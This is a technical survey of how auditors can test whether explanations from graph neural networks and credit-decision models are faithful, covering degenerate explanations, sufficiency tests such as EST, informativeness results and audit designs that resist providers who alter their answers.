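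An extension of the theorem covers groups of nodes, which need not appear in every graph. The same designs can do at least as well with uninformative groups as with the true explanation, provided the uninformative groups are no larger. The theorem does not apply to a sixth design, DIR, because DIR always keeps a fixed share of the graph instead of penalizing length.

The theorem shows that degenerate solutions exist and are optimal, but not that ordinary training will find them. Azzolin and colleagues did find similar explanations in some normally trained models.

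### Explanations that are false by construction

Before this work, researchers mostly validated faithfulness measures in two ways. Some compared a measure's scores with explanations that people had marked as correct. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model can reach the right answer by a route that nobody marked. Others scrambled explanations step by step and checked that the scores got worse. This shows whether a measure can rank explanations, but not whether it would reject one known to be false.

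Models that give degenerate explanations provide the missing test cases. Azzolin and colleagues trained three model designs (GSAT, SMGNN and DIR) on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations chosen in advance.

| Dataset | Question the model answers | Designated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RBGV | Are there more blue nodes than red? | The green or the violet node |
| MNISTsp | Which handwritten digit is this? (The image is a graph of small patches.) | Background patches near two corners |
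| MUTAG | Does this molecule cause mutations? | Its hydrogen atoms or its carbon atoms |
| SST2P | Is this sentence positive or negative? | A comma or a period |

Accuracy mostly did not fall much. It stayed at 99% or more on RBGV and fell by at most two percentage points on the sentences. On the digits, DIR's accuracy rose from 42% to 95%, so encoding the answer in the explanation may even have made training easier.

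The evidence that these explanations are false is strongest for RBGV and the sentences, because the researchers added the irrelevant nodes themselves. They attached one comma and one period to every sentence as isolated nodes with fixed values, so neither could carry any information about the sentiment. The evidence is weaker for the molecules, because hydrogen and carbon atoms are real parts of them. The argument that these atoms are irrelevant is that they are about as frequent in molecules that cause mutations as in those that don't.

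The models also had to show the designated explanations reliably. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and design, the explanations shown matched the designated ones with an F1 score, a standard measure of overlap, of at least 92%. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, at 59%. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to test sentences that differed from the training sentences. In the examples they inspected, the words that mattered still received low scores, but this combination is a less clean test than the others.

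The auditor applies the strict rule with up to 50 perturbations per explanation, and the ideal rejection ratio is 100%.

### What each measure changes

Azzolin and colleagues tested three established sufficiency measures, which change only the part of the graph outside the explanation:

- Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation. There is only one way to do this, so a larger audit budget makes no difference.
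- RFid− keeps all the nodes but deletes edges outside the explanation at random, each with a probability of 90%.
- Suf replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph that has the same label, and attaches the explanation to it at random.

The necessity measures delete some or all of the explanation instead. Fid+ deletes all of it, RFid+ deletes each of its edges with 10% probability, and Nec deletes a fixed number of its edges, set at 10% of the average graph's size.

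Counterfactual fidelity (CF) leaves the graph unchanged and replaces the relevance scores with random ones, both inside and outside the explanation, then runs only the classifier. The auditor therefore needs the raw scores and separate access to the classifier, which a provider may refuse to give. For the other measures, the auditor only needs to be able to query the model freely.

The last row of the table below shows the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), a new measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose. It keeps the explanation and deletes random nodes and edges from the rest of the graph. Each entry gives the lowest and highest rejection ratios among the three designs, each averaged over five training runs.

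| Measure | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| RFid+ | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| Nec | – | 44–55% | 53–57% | – |
| CF | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The dashes mark datasets where the explanation is an isolated node, so it has no edges to delete.

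The same measure can work well on one dataset and fail on another. Suf rejected 99% of the false explanations for molecules but none of those that SMGNN gave on RBGV. RFid− shows a similar split, fairly clearly because it deletes only edges. Deleting edges destroys the digit shapes that the digit models relied on, but it doesn't change the node colors that the answers on RBGV depend on. An auditor who doesn't know what a provider's model relies on can't tell in advance whether a measure will work.

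For an auditor facing an unfamiliar model, a measure's lowest rejection rate matters more than its highest. EST's lowest rate was 48% of false explanations, compared with 8% for Fid−, 5% for CF, 4% for Fid+, and 0% for Suf and RFid−.

Another measure narrowly beat EST in 5 of the 12 combinations. On the molecules, Suf rejected 99% of the false explanations for all three designs, against 94–97% for EST. CF beat EST by 50% to 49% on RBGV with GSAT, and Fid− did the same on the sentences with DIR. These one-point gaps are well within the variation between training runs. Suf's lead on the molecules is also less impressive than it looks, because in a separate check Suf rejected many explanations that contained everything the model needed.

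Some measures also varied widely between runs of the same design. For GSAT on the sentences, Fid− rejected 51% on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points. An auditor could get a very different result if the provider retrained the model.

Average scores would have been even more misleading. On the sentences, the model's probabilities shifted by about 0.01 on average under Suf, where 0 is perfect. On the molecules, the false explanations averaged 0.69 to 0.79 on Fid+, where higher is better. A provider could have published either figure as evidence that its explanations were faithful.

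### One graph worked by hand

The hand-built model for RBGV shows how a false explanation passes an audit. In a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, red outnumbers blue, so the extractor selects the green node as the explanation and the model answers 0. The auditor then tries each kind of change.

| Change to the graph | Red and blue nodes left | Extractor selects | Answer | Verdict |
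|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except green (Fid−) | 0 red, 0 blue | Green | 0 | Accept |
| Delete edges outside the explanation (RFid−) | 3 red, 2 blue | Green | 0 | Accept |
| Swap the rest for that of another graph labeled 0 (Suf) | For example, 5 red, 4 blue | Green | 0 | Accept |
| Delete green (Fid+) | 3 red, 2 blue | Nothing, as green is gone | Unsure | Accept |
| Keep only green, violet and the two blue nodes (EST) | 0 red, 2 blue | Violet | 1 | Reject |

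Fid− accepts the explanation because deleting all the red and blue nodes leaves a tie, which still counts as "at least as many" red as blue, so the answer stays at 0. If the explanation had been the violet node, the same deletion would have changed the answer, and Fid− would have rejected the explanation. In this model, Fid− can therefore reject only one of the two degenerate explanations.

Suf can't detect either of them. Graphs with the same label have the same majority color, so swapping one for another never changes the answer. This probably explains Suf's near-zero results for the trained models on RBGV.

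Fid+ fails for a more basic reason, which is that the classifier does depend on the green node, since that node carries the code for the answer. Deleting the node removes the code and makes the output uncertain, so the node passes the test as necessary. The same would happen with any degenerate explanation of this form, so Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity measures unsuitable for finding such explanations. Requiring an explanation to pass both a sufficiency test and a necessity test doesn't solve the problem, because the green node passes both Fid− and Fid+.

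RFid+ and Nec rejected about half or more of the false explanations on the digits and molecules, but this is weak evidence in their favor. Both measures remove only some of the explanation's edges, and the strict rule rejects an explanation if even one removal leaves the answer unchanged. Small removals will often do that even when the explanation is true.

EST rejects the green node because keeping only some of the remaining nodes can reverse the majority. The violet node has to stay in this example because the extractor would otherwise have nothing to select for the new answer.

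### Why a wider set of changes catches more

Azzolin and colleagues define EST as the largest change in the model's output over every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

The function d measures the difference between two outputs. In the benchmark, the auditor checks only whether the answer changed. An "extension", written G′, is the explanation plus some, all or none of the other nodes and edges.

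Every graph that Fid− or RFid− can produce is one of these extensions, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. An auditor who tried every extension would therefore reject everything either measure rejects, and probably more. This doesn't hold for Suf, which brings in material from other graphs, or for CF, which changes the scores instead of the graph.

Trying every extension is possible only for tiny graphs. The example has six nodes besides green, which makes 64 combinations of nodes to keep. With 60 other nodes there are about 10¹⁸. EST therefore takes a random sample:

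1. Keep all the nodes in the explanation, and keep each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Do the same with the edges between the nodes that are left.
3. Run the model on the result and compare its answer with the original one.
4. Repeat until the audit budget is used up, and keep the largest change.

In the worked example, about 9% of random samples keep the violet node and more blue nodes than red ones, so 50 tries will find at least one such sample 99% of the time. When one color has a large majority, though, a random half of the nodes almost always has the same majority. In a graph with 40 red and 20 blue nodes, the share falls to about 0.16%, and 50 tries find one only about 7% of the time. RBGV graphs can have up to 100 red and blue nodes, so this is a likely reason why EST rejected only about half of the explanations there.

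For GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection ratio rose steadily with the number of perturbations, reaching about 65%. The other measures either didn't improve or leveled off at around 17%, because extra perturbations don't help if none of the permitted changes can reverse the answer.

Random sampling also explains how Fid− can beat EST, even though the one altered graph that Fid− uses is among the extensions EST samples from. If there are 20 nodes outside the explanation, a random sample has about a one-in-a-million chance of dropping all of them. An auditor could add the graph without those nodes to the 50 random ones, which would take one more query.

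With a ratio of 48%, EST missed about half of the false explanations for RBGV, so it would be a poor basis for telling an individual applicant that a letter is true. It could still be enough to judge the provider as a whole. If all of a provider's explanations were degenerate and the auditor tested 100, EST would reject about 50 and Suf at most about three. The 50 rejections would be alarming as long as EST rarely rejects true explanations.

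### False explanations that look right

Most readers would be suspicious of explanations that highlight commas or background patches. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations that people would find convincing. They colored two corner patches of each digit image so that the color indicated the digit, and treated the color as a stand-in for a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. The models' explanations left out the colored corners and showed the digit and its immediate surroundings, which researchers usually count as the correct explanation.

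The models relied heavily on the color. Their accuracy was close to 100%, but it fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT when the researchers swapped the colors between digits. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, roughly chance for ten digits, so the models needed the digit as well. The explanations were therefore incomplete, whereas the degenerate ones include nothing relevant.

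EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's. Fid− did about as well, with 51% and 45%. RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's and 16% of GSAT's, probably because the color belongs to the nodes and RFid− removes only edges. Comparing the explanations with the usual "correct" ones would have given both models nearly perfect scores.

### Why the choice of measure matters so much

Azzolin and colleagues found in 2025 that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable, which helps explain these results. They fitted the common measures into a template, much like the recipe of Shanklin and colleagues, that defines the score as the average change in output over a distribution of altered graphs.

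They then proved that changing only the distribution can move an explanation's score across the whole scale. For sufficiency, this requires only that some altered graph still contains the explanation but completely changes the model's output. For example, the green node gets a perfect sufficiency score if the auditor always tries the graph with everything else deleted, but the worst possible score if the auditor always tries the graph with only the green, violet and blue nodes.

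Less extreme choices can also change which model looks best. They tested three designs on artificial graphs, where the model had to recognize a small shape attached to a larger structure. When the perturbations combined swaps with random edge deletions, a design called LECI scored highest on sufficiency, with 81 out of 100 to GSAT's 78. With edge deletions alone, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the reversal mainly shows that such rankings are fragile. On a third dataset, of colored digits, the order stayed the same throughout.

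The 2025 paper also found that the necessity measures Fid+ and RFid+ can't detect irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose a decision depends on one edge. Deleting that edge alone has the same effect as deleting it along with 100 irrelevant ones, so Fid+ gives both explanations the same score. When the researchers enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the RFid+ score rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The score on Nec, a measure they designed to penalize irrelevant edges, fell from 54 to 34.

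Nec and this form of Suf both come from the 2025 paper, so the 2026 benchmark tested the group's own earlier measures alongside others'. A measure that corrects one fault may not correct another. Nec dealt with padding but missed about half of the degenerate explanations it could be applied to, and Suf missed nearly all of them on two datasets.

Stricter tests than EST are also possible. The 2025 paper places deletion-only tests at the loose end of the range, because an auditor could also add nodes and edges or change the nodes' features. An explanation that passes this stricter test also survives every deletion, but one that survives every deletion may fail the stricter test.

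"Deleting an edge" can mean removing it from the graph or keeping it but blocking the information that passes along it (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*). Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbors, and an auditor wants to delete two of those edges. If the auditor removes them from the graph, the remaining message gets full weight in the average. If the auditor only blocks the two messages, the remaining one still has a weight of one third.

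To measure the effect, they ranked edges by importance under each meaning and scored both rankings under both meanings. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network type, the gap between the two rankings depended on the meaning used for scoring. In nine, each ranking got the better score under the meaning that had produced it. For networks that simply add up their messages, the two meanings are mathematically equivalent, and the measured differences were no more than rounding error. The networks in the benchmark of known-false explanations also add up their messages, so the ambiguity probably had little effect there, but an auditor can't assume the same of a provider's model.

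Di Mauro and colleagues didn't use explanations known to be false, so their results don't show which meaning would catch more of them. They recommend that anyone who publishes a fidelity score state exactly what they removed and how they measured the change in output.

Developers still rely on these scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares a new explanation method with older ones by Fid+ and Fid−. It warns that altered graphs may differ from the data the model was trained on, and uses the scores only to compare methods under shared conditions. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) reports average fidelity on ten datasets. A lower Fid− is better, but a provider that reports a low score to an auditor has shown only that its explanations pass one particular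 deletion test, which the green node also passes. Azzolin and colleagues argue that a bank certifying its own explanations as faithful should have to disclose which changes it tried.

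## What does an acceptance or a rejection establish?

Even if a bank discloses every change it tried, its test can still accept an unfaithful explanation (a false acceptance) or reject a faithful one (a false rejection). Running the test on explanations known to be unfaithful can reveal only false acceptances.

### Why a faithful explanation can fail

Suppose the bank's letter says it refused an applicant because of low income and high debts. The auditor keeps those two details and blanks out some others, including the address history, and the model now approves the application. The model may have relied on the address history, in which case the letter omitted a reason. Or the model may never have processed an application without an address, in which case its answer is arbitrary. The auditor can't tell which from the changed decision alone.

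EST, the test that keeps the explanation and deletes random parts of the rest, has this problem, as did earlier measures. Azzolin and colleagues argue that nobody can separate the two causes without access to the model or the data it normally handles, so they accept some false rejections to keep users from being deceived.

A rejection, unlike an acceptance, at least gives the auditor a specific altered input on which the answer changed. The bank can run that input itself and argue that no real applicant looks like it.

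Even when the altered input is realistic, failing a sufficiency test shows only that an explanation is incomplete, not that anyone made it up. In one ordinary training run on the colored graphs, GSAT's explanation was usually a single red node when red was in the majority and a single blue node when blue was. Color does matter, but one node isn't enough because the model has to count them all, and EST rejected 59% of these explanations. A company that sends an American adverse action notice doesn't promise that the reasons in it always lead to refusal, so a sufficiency test could reject an honest notice.

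### Testing the tests on sufficient explanations

To measure false rejections, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs to give explanations that contain everything the model needs. For the colored graphs, these were all the red nodes when the answer was 0 and all the blue nodes when it was 1. For the handwritten digits, they were the digit and its immediate surroundings. A good sufficiency test should reject almost none of these explanations. The table gives the lowest and highest rejection ratios among the three designs, both for these explanations and for the false ones.

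| Measure | Colored graphs, false | Colored graphs, sufficient | Digits, false | Digits, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 1% | 65–93% | 1–22% |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 0–1% | 99% | 1–15% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 76–93% | 99% | 35–86% |
| CF | 5–50% | 13–57% | 91–95% | 7–93% |
| EST | 48–49% | 1% | 100% | 1–7% |

On the colored graphs, Suf accepted nearly all the false explanations and rejected most of the sufficient ones, so a rejection by Suf would have been evidence in an explanation's favor.

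The likely reason is that Suf can add nodes that change the correct answer, not that its inputs are strange. Take a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, where the explanation is the three red nodes. Suf replaces the two blue nodes with the nodes outside the explanation of another graph labeled 0. If that graph has ten red nodes and nine blue ones, its explanation is the ten red nodes, so Suf brings over the nine blue ones. The new graph has three red nodes and nine blue ones, so the model correctly labels it 1, and Suf rejects the explanation. The three red nodes guarantee the label 0 if the auditor only deletes other nodes, but not if the auditor can add blue ones. Whether this is a false rejection depends on whether the explanation was meant to hold only under deletions or also under additions.

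EST did well in this check, but the check was easy, and Azzolin and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. The explanations were deliberately long and may have included parts the model didn't need, which made EST less likely to reject them. A provider's explanations would usually be shorter, so EST might reject more than the 1–7% of faithful explanations it rejected here.

### Why extra tries can only add rejections

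Under the strict rule, no later result can reverse a rejection, so a larger audit budget can raise the rejection ratio but never lower it. When a larger budget raised EST's ratio to about 65% on the colored graphs, every extra rejection was correct because all the explanations were false. With a provider's ordinary explanations, some of the extra rejections would be of faithful explanations.

An audit can reach the wrong verdict if it rejects an explanation whenever at least one of *b* random changes to the input alters the model's answer. If each change alters the answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, the audit rejects the explanation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*. Suppose 2% of changes alter the answer when the explanation is false, and 0.1% do when it is faithful, because a few altered inputs are so odd that the model's answer is arbitrary.

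| Explanation | 50 tries | 500 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (*p* = 2%) | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Faithful (*p* = 0.1%) | 5% | 39% | 99% |

With 5,000 tries, the test rejects practically every explanation, faithful or not. The auditor should fix the number of tries in advance and measure how often the test rejects faithful explanations at that number.

### When most rejections are wrong

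How far to trust a rejection also depends on how common false explanations are. In an invented example, a bank issues 1,000 explanations, of which 50 are false. The auditor's test rejects 96% of the false explanations and 10% of the faithful ones.

| | False | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 48 | 95 | 143 |
| Accepted | 2 | 855 | 857 |

Only 48 of the 143 rejections are correct, or about a third. The share is this low because there are 19 times as many faithful explanations as false ones, so even a modest error rate on the faithful ones produces more wrong rejections than correct ones. If half of the bank's explanations were false, 480 of the same test's 530 rejections would be correct, or 91%.

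A test that misses more false explanations can still give more trustworthy rejections. On the colored graphs, EST rejected about 48% of false explanations and 1% of sufficient ones. At those rates, it would reject 24 of the bank's 50 false explanations and about 10 of the 950 faithful ones, so roughly 7 in 10 rejections would be correct. Its acceptances would be less trustworthy than the first test's, because about 2.7% of the accepted explanations would be false, compared with 0.2% after the first test and 5% before testing.

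The auditor can still estimate the overall share of false explanations, even when individual rejections are unreliable. If the test rejects a share *s* of false explanations and a share *q* of faithful ones, and the overall rejection ratio is *r*, then:

Share of false explanations = (*r* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

In the example, this gives (0.143 − 0.10) / (0.96 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to *q*. If the test rejected 14% of this bank's faithful explanations, the same 143 rejections would imply that only about 0.4% of its explanations were false. The benchmark results vary so much between datasets that an auditor can't simply take *s* and *q* from a published table.

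### What passing the test leaves open

If an explanation is tested with 50 random changes and none alters the answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such changes would. A rare change could still alter the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for EST, but it holds only if the auditor tries every possible extension.

They also ran EST on models trained in the ordinary way, with some settings adjusted to encourage short explanations. The last column of the table describes what they found in the runs they inspected.

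| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNISTsp) | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | Background patches |
| Digits (MNISTsp) | GSAT | 95% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Sentences (SST2P) | DIR | 83% | 49.5% | Punctuation and filler words |
| Sentences (SST2P) | SMGNN | 83% | 4.3% | Words that express emotion |
| Sentences (SST2P) | GSAT | 84% | 0% | The whole sentence |

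The first row is good evidence that degenerate explanations can arise without intent to deceive. SMGNN couldn't have recognized 87% of the digits from background patches alone, so the rejections were almost certainly right. EST also rejected most of the explanations from GSAT and SMGNN on the molecules. Those rejections are harder to judge, as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody fully knows which atoms should matter.

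GSAT's rejection ratio on the sentences is the lowest in the experiment because its explanations left EST with nothing to delete. GSAT gave every word a relevance score close to 1, and everything above the cutoff of 0.9 counted as part of the explanation. No sufficiency test could have rejected these explanations, whatever the model did, so the low ratio doesn't show that they are the best. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST can't detect padding, meaning irrelevant material alongside the relevant parts.

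The auditing theory of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg has the same gap in a different form. If an explanation's region contains only the applicant, its rule can't be wrong about anyone else, so its local loss is zero. For example, if a bank's refusal letter lists all 20 of an applicant's details as the reason, the region it describes probably contains nobody else. The letter would be true and would pass the audit, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

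An audit therefore needs to require that explanations have enough content, as well as test whether they are faithful. The auditor could limit the number of factors an explanation may name, or require it to apply to at least, say, 1% of the population. A limit on length isn't enough by itself, since pressure to be brief can produce degenerate explanations.

### When an explanation narrows things down

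*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines content more generally. It starts from an explanation that only repeats the decision, such as "the model refused the applicant because the model refused the applicant", which is perfectly faithful but useless. It proposes that an explanation should narrow down which model could be in use more than the decision alone does.

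Suppose a model has only two yes-or-no inputs, low income and high debts. There are four kinds of applicant, and each can be approved or refused, so 16 models are possible. The bank refuses someone with low income and high debts, which leaves eight possible models. If the bank's letter states that the model refuses everyone with a low income, four remain. If it states that the model refuses everyone with both a low income and high debts, eight still remain, because the refusal had already established that.

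With realistic inputs, there are infinitely many possible models, so counting them doesn't work. Günther and colleagues measure the set's flexibility instead, using a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity:

Complexity = E [ max over *g* of (1/n) × the sum of σᵢ *g*(xᵢ) ]

The auditor picks *n* random people and assigns each one a random decision σᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The maximum is how closely the best-fitting model *g* in the set matches those decisions, and E averages this over many draws. If the models in the set can match any pattern, the model in use could still be making its decisions in almost any way. An explanation is informative if it makes this average strictly smaller. In the small example, with one random person and all four kinds of applicant equally common, the average is 0.75 after the decision alone, falls to 0.5 after the letter about low income, and stays at 0.75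 after the other letter.

Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the auditor already knows about the model. If the model is known to be linear, the auditor can work out the whole model from its output and gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) for one applicant. If it could be any differentiable function, the gradient for one applicant doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions about any finite list of other applicants, because the function can bend sharply right next to that applicant. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other common explanation methods.

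| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchors rule with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Some counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the model's score can't change quickly and the bank discloses the new score |

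The result for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP scores depend on the model's behavior far from the applicant. That dependence is limited to the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore match any set of decisions for a sample of other people and still produce the required scores through its outputs elsewhere.

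The provider can restore informativeness by disclosing something about the model, such as a limit on its depth, or by making a stronger claim. An Anchors rule with no exceptions is informative for trees of any depth if its region covers a positive share of the population. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the *nearest* one is also informative, because it implies that everyone closer to the applicant got the same decision. For gradients, the provider can guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly in a stated area around the applicant, although the proof also needs a limit on the size of the gradients.

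These stronger claims are easier to refute than to confirm. Common software doesn't guarantee that the counterfactuals it returns are the nearest ones. If the provider instead discloses a fact about the model, the auditor has to verify that fact too.

Günther and colleagues conclude that it is hard to imagine current methods being suitable for audits or for the EU's AI Act unless the explanations come with more information. Their results hold even if the provider is honest, and collecting many uninformative explanations doesn't help. They also consider the objection that an explanation need only account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that every practical method examines the model's behavior on other inputs, so the explanation ought to reveal something about that behavior.

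Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation is very strict about exceptions but lenient about coverage. Under it, a rule that holds for 97% of a large region is uninformative if the tree could have any depth. Yet anyone who believed the rule would know that a random person in the region has a 97% chance of refusal. The complexity measure doesn't reflect this because it is calculated by choosing the best-fitting model after drawing the sample, and some tree with 3% exceptions can always fit the people drawn. A perfect rule that covers one person in a billion, however, counts as informative, because any reduction in the measure is enough. Günther and colleagues leave measuring *how much* an explanation reveals to future work. Until then, an auditor can get a more useful indication from the share of the population a rule covers and its error rate there.

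### The smallest explanation that gives the same answer

Explanations of graph networks can be correct in a narrow sense but fail to identify the model. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest part of a graph that, given to the model on its own, produces the same answer as the whole graph. The paper calls this a minimal explanation (a "trivial explanation" in an earlier version). It proves that several popular self-explaining designs reach the best value of their training objective exactly when they give such explanations. The proof assumes perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing relevance scores.

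Two different models can have the same minimal explanations. Suppose one model checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. For a triangle, both models output yes, and any single edge is a minimal explanation for either one. The two models have the same minimal explanations on every graph where they give the same output.

The difference would matter a lot to a borrower. Suppose one bank refuses anyone with a missed payment on any account, and another refuses only people with missed payments on all their accounts. If an applicant has three accounts and has missed a payment on each, either bank could send a letter that names just one of them. Correcting that one record would be enough to get the loan at the second bank, but the applicant would have to correct all three at the first.

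Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation and checks that the answer stays the same. A minimal explanation meets this condition by definition, so Fid− can't reject it. EST can reject some minimal explanations. In the triangle, the auditor keeps the named edge and the third node but deletes that node's edges. The first model's answer doesn't change, because the graph still has an edge. The second model's answer changes because the third node is now isolated, so EST rejects the explanation for that model.

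A minimal explanation can be good when the model looks for a particular pattern, such as a certain group of atoms. The smallest part of the input that gives the same answer then guarantees that answer, however much of the rest the auditor restores. But such an explanation can still fail a necessity test. In the triangle, deleting one edge leaves two others, so the first model still answers yes. The single edge therefore scores zero for necessity, and so zero for faithfulness on a scale that combines necessity with sufficiency. A rejection on that basis shows that the stated reason wasn't the only one, but the reason may still be true.

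### Who pays for a wrong verdict

A false acceptance mostly hurts the applicant. Someone who believes a false letter about income may spend a year trying to earn more when the model relied on the zip code. A false rejection does the applicant less harm if the bank then sends a better explanation, but it can also cast doubt on a true reason the applicant could have acted on. In the illustrative audit, rejecting all 143 letters withdraws 95 true ones to stop 48 false ones. That is worthwhile if a false acceptance is at least twice as harmful as a false rejection, which seems likely for most applicants.

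The bank has more to lose from false rejections, because it has to defend or replace 95 accurate letters. If that happens often, the bank has a reason to lengthen its explanations until none of them fail. Without a content requirement, the auditor would record this as an improvement.

How often a regulator's rejections need to be right depends on what follows them. Being right a third of the time is very good for choosing letters to investigate, since only 5% of letters picked at random would be false, but it is far too low to justify fining every rejected letter. The regulator could use a strict test to select letters, then check whether the altered input behind each rejection resembles a real applicant and whether the letter was presented as complete.

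Regulators should also be careful with acceptances, because a bank may cite one in later disputes. Bordt and colleagues consider after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes in adversarial settings. They would object that even a faithful letter may be the one, out of many possible letters, that best suits the bank. A published acceptance should therefore state the test, the audit budget and the content requirement, and say that the auditor did not assess whether the bank chose its reasons fairly.

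## What would more access or a formal proof add?

Most of these tests rely on the bank to answer the auditor with the same model that decides real cases. Of the several remedies, the one that asks least of the bank needs only a second place to collect answers, while the most demanding would have the bank replace its model with one designed for checking.

### A second source of answers

Regulators often query a company's system through an audit interface that the company builds and runs. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with no other source can't detect altered answers if those answers meet the required standard. Their Two-Source Audit Model (2SAM) adds a source that the company can't tailor to the audit, such as its public website.

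2SAM is designed for fairness audits, which compare approval rates and don't involve explanations. The auditor queries the audit interface and divides women's approval rate by men's. A company with a ratio below 80% fails. The auditor then collects some cases from the public source, compares them with the audit interface's answers, and counts the mismatches. The auditor treats too many mismatches as evidence of manipulation, even if the ratio passes.

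Even an honest company will produce some mismatches if the two sources record different things. A hiring company's audit interface may have a field for gender while its public form accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the first name. If the matching is right with probability *p* and the company altered a share *a* of its answers, the auditor should expect:

Mismatch rate = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

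Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit on the Adult data. Their model's approval ratio was 0.24, and the company had to reverse 32% of women's refusals to raise it to 0.8. The rule for guessing gender was right for 94.2% of names. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest company. With about 340 cross-checks, it detected the manipulation every time, but its estimate of the approval ratio had a very wide margin of error.

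The 70% is lower than the formula would predict. In 127 checks, an honest company should produce about 7 mismatches, and a company that altered 32% of all its answers should produce about 43, a difference that is almost impossible to miss. The 70% is probably lower because the simulated company altered only answers about women it had refused, who were a minority of the cases.

The auditor must get the normal mismatch rate from a source other than the company. If the company could persuade the auditor that 34% is normal, 43 mismatches would not suggest manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always hide its manipulation if it supplies this figure.

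The letters that applicants already hold are the obvious second source of explanations. Members of a consumer group could let the auditor resubmit their exact details through the audit interface and compare the results with their letters. With identical inputs, the bank could hardly explain a different decision unless it had changed its model in the meantime. A different explanation would be weaker evidence, because LIME uses random samples and can give two explanations for the same person even when the bank is honest.

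A match would show only that both channels give the same letter, which may still be false. The cross-check also covers only people who actually applied. A sufficiency test needs altered applications, for which no letters exist, so a bank could answer truthfully for past applicants and use a different model for everything else.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

A company that knows which cases the auditor will count can change just those answers. In a fairness audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point in approval rates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, published in August, propose to hide the choice of cases:

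1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company records its answer to every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches the answers by private information retrieval. This is a cryptographic method that lets the company's server return a record without revealing to the company which record it was.
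4. The auditor calculates the gap in approval rates from the subset.

The auditor also includes a few canaries, which are cases whose true answer it already knows. If the company changes the answer to a canary, the auditor can detect it. The table shows how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of its unfairness, and the chance that an auditor using 50 canaries would detect the changes.

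| Data and protected trait | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures come from formulas, and the improvement depends on the assumption that the company is cautious. The company has to make four times as many changes, but the candidate set is twice as large as the audited set, so the share of answers changed only doubles. It doubles because the company doesn't know which cases count and removes the whole gap, instead of half, to be safe. By the same formulas, a company willing to fail the audit about half the time could change the same share of answers as before, and the canaries would catch it no more often.

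The cryptography itself is cheap. Fetching one answer from a database of one gigabyte takes about a tenth of a second.

An audit of explanations could use the same idea in two rounds. The bank would first send letters for, say, 1,000 applicants. The auditor would then prepare 50 altered copies of each application, keeping whatever the letter named. The bank would commit to all 50,000 decisions before the auditor secretly opened some of them. But the bank could pass any sufficiency test by repeating the original decision for every altered copy. Hiding which decisions were opened wouldn't expose this unless the auditor already knew the true decisions for some of the copies.

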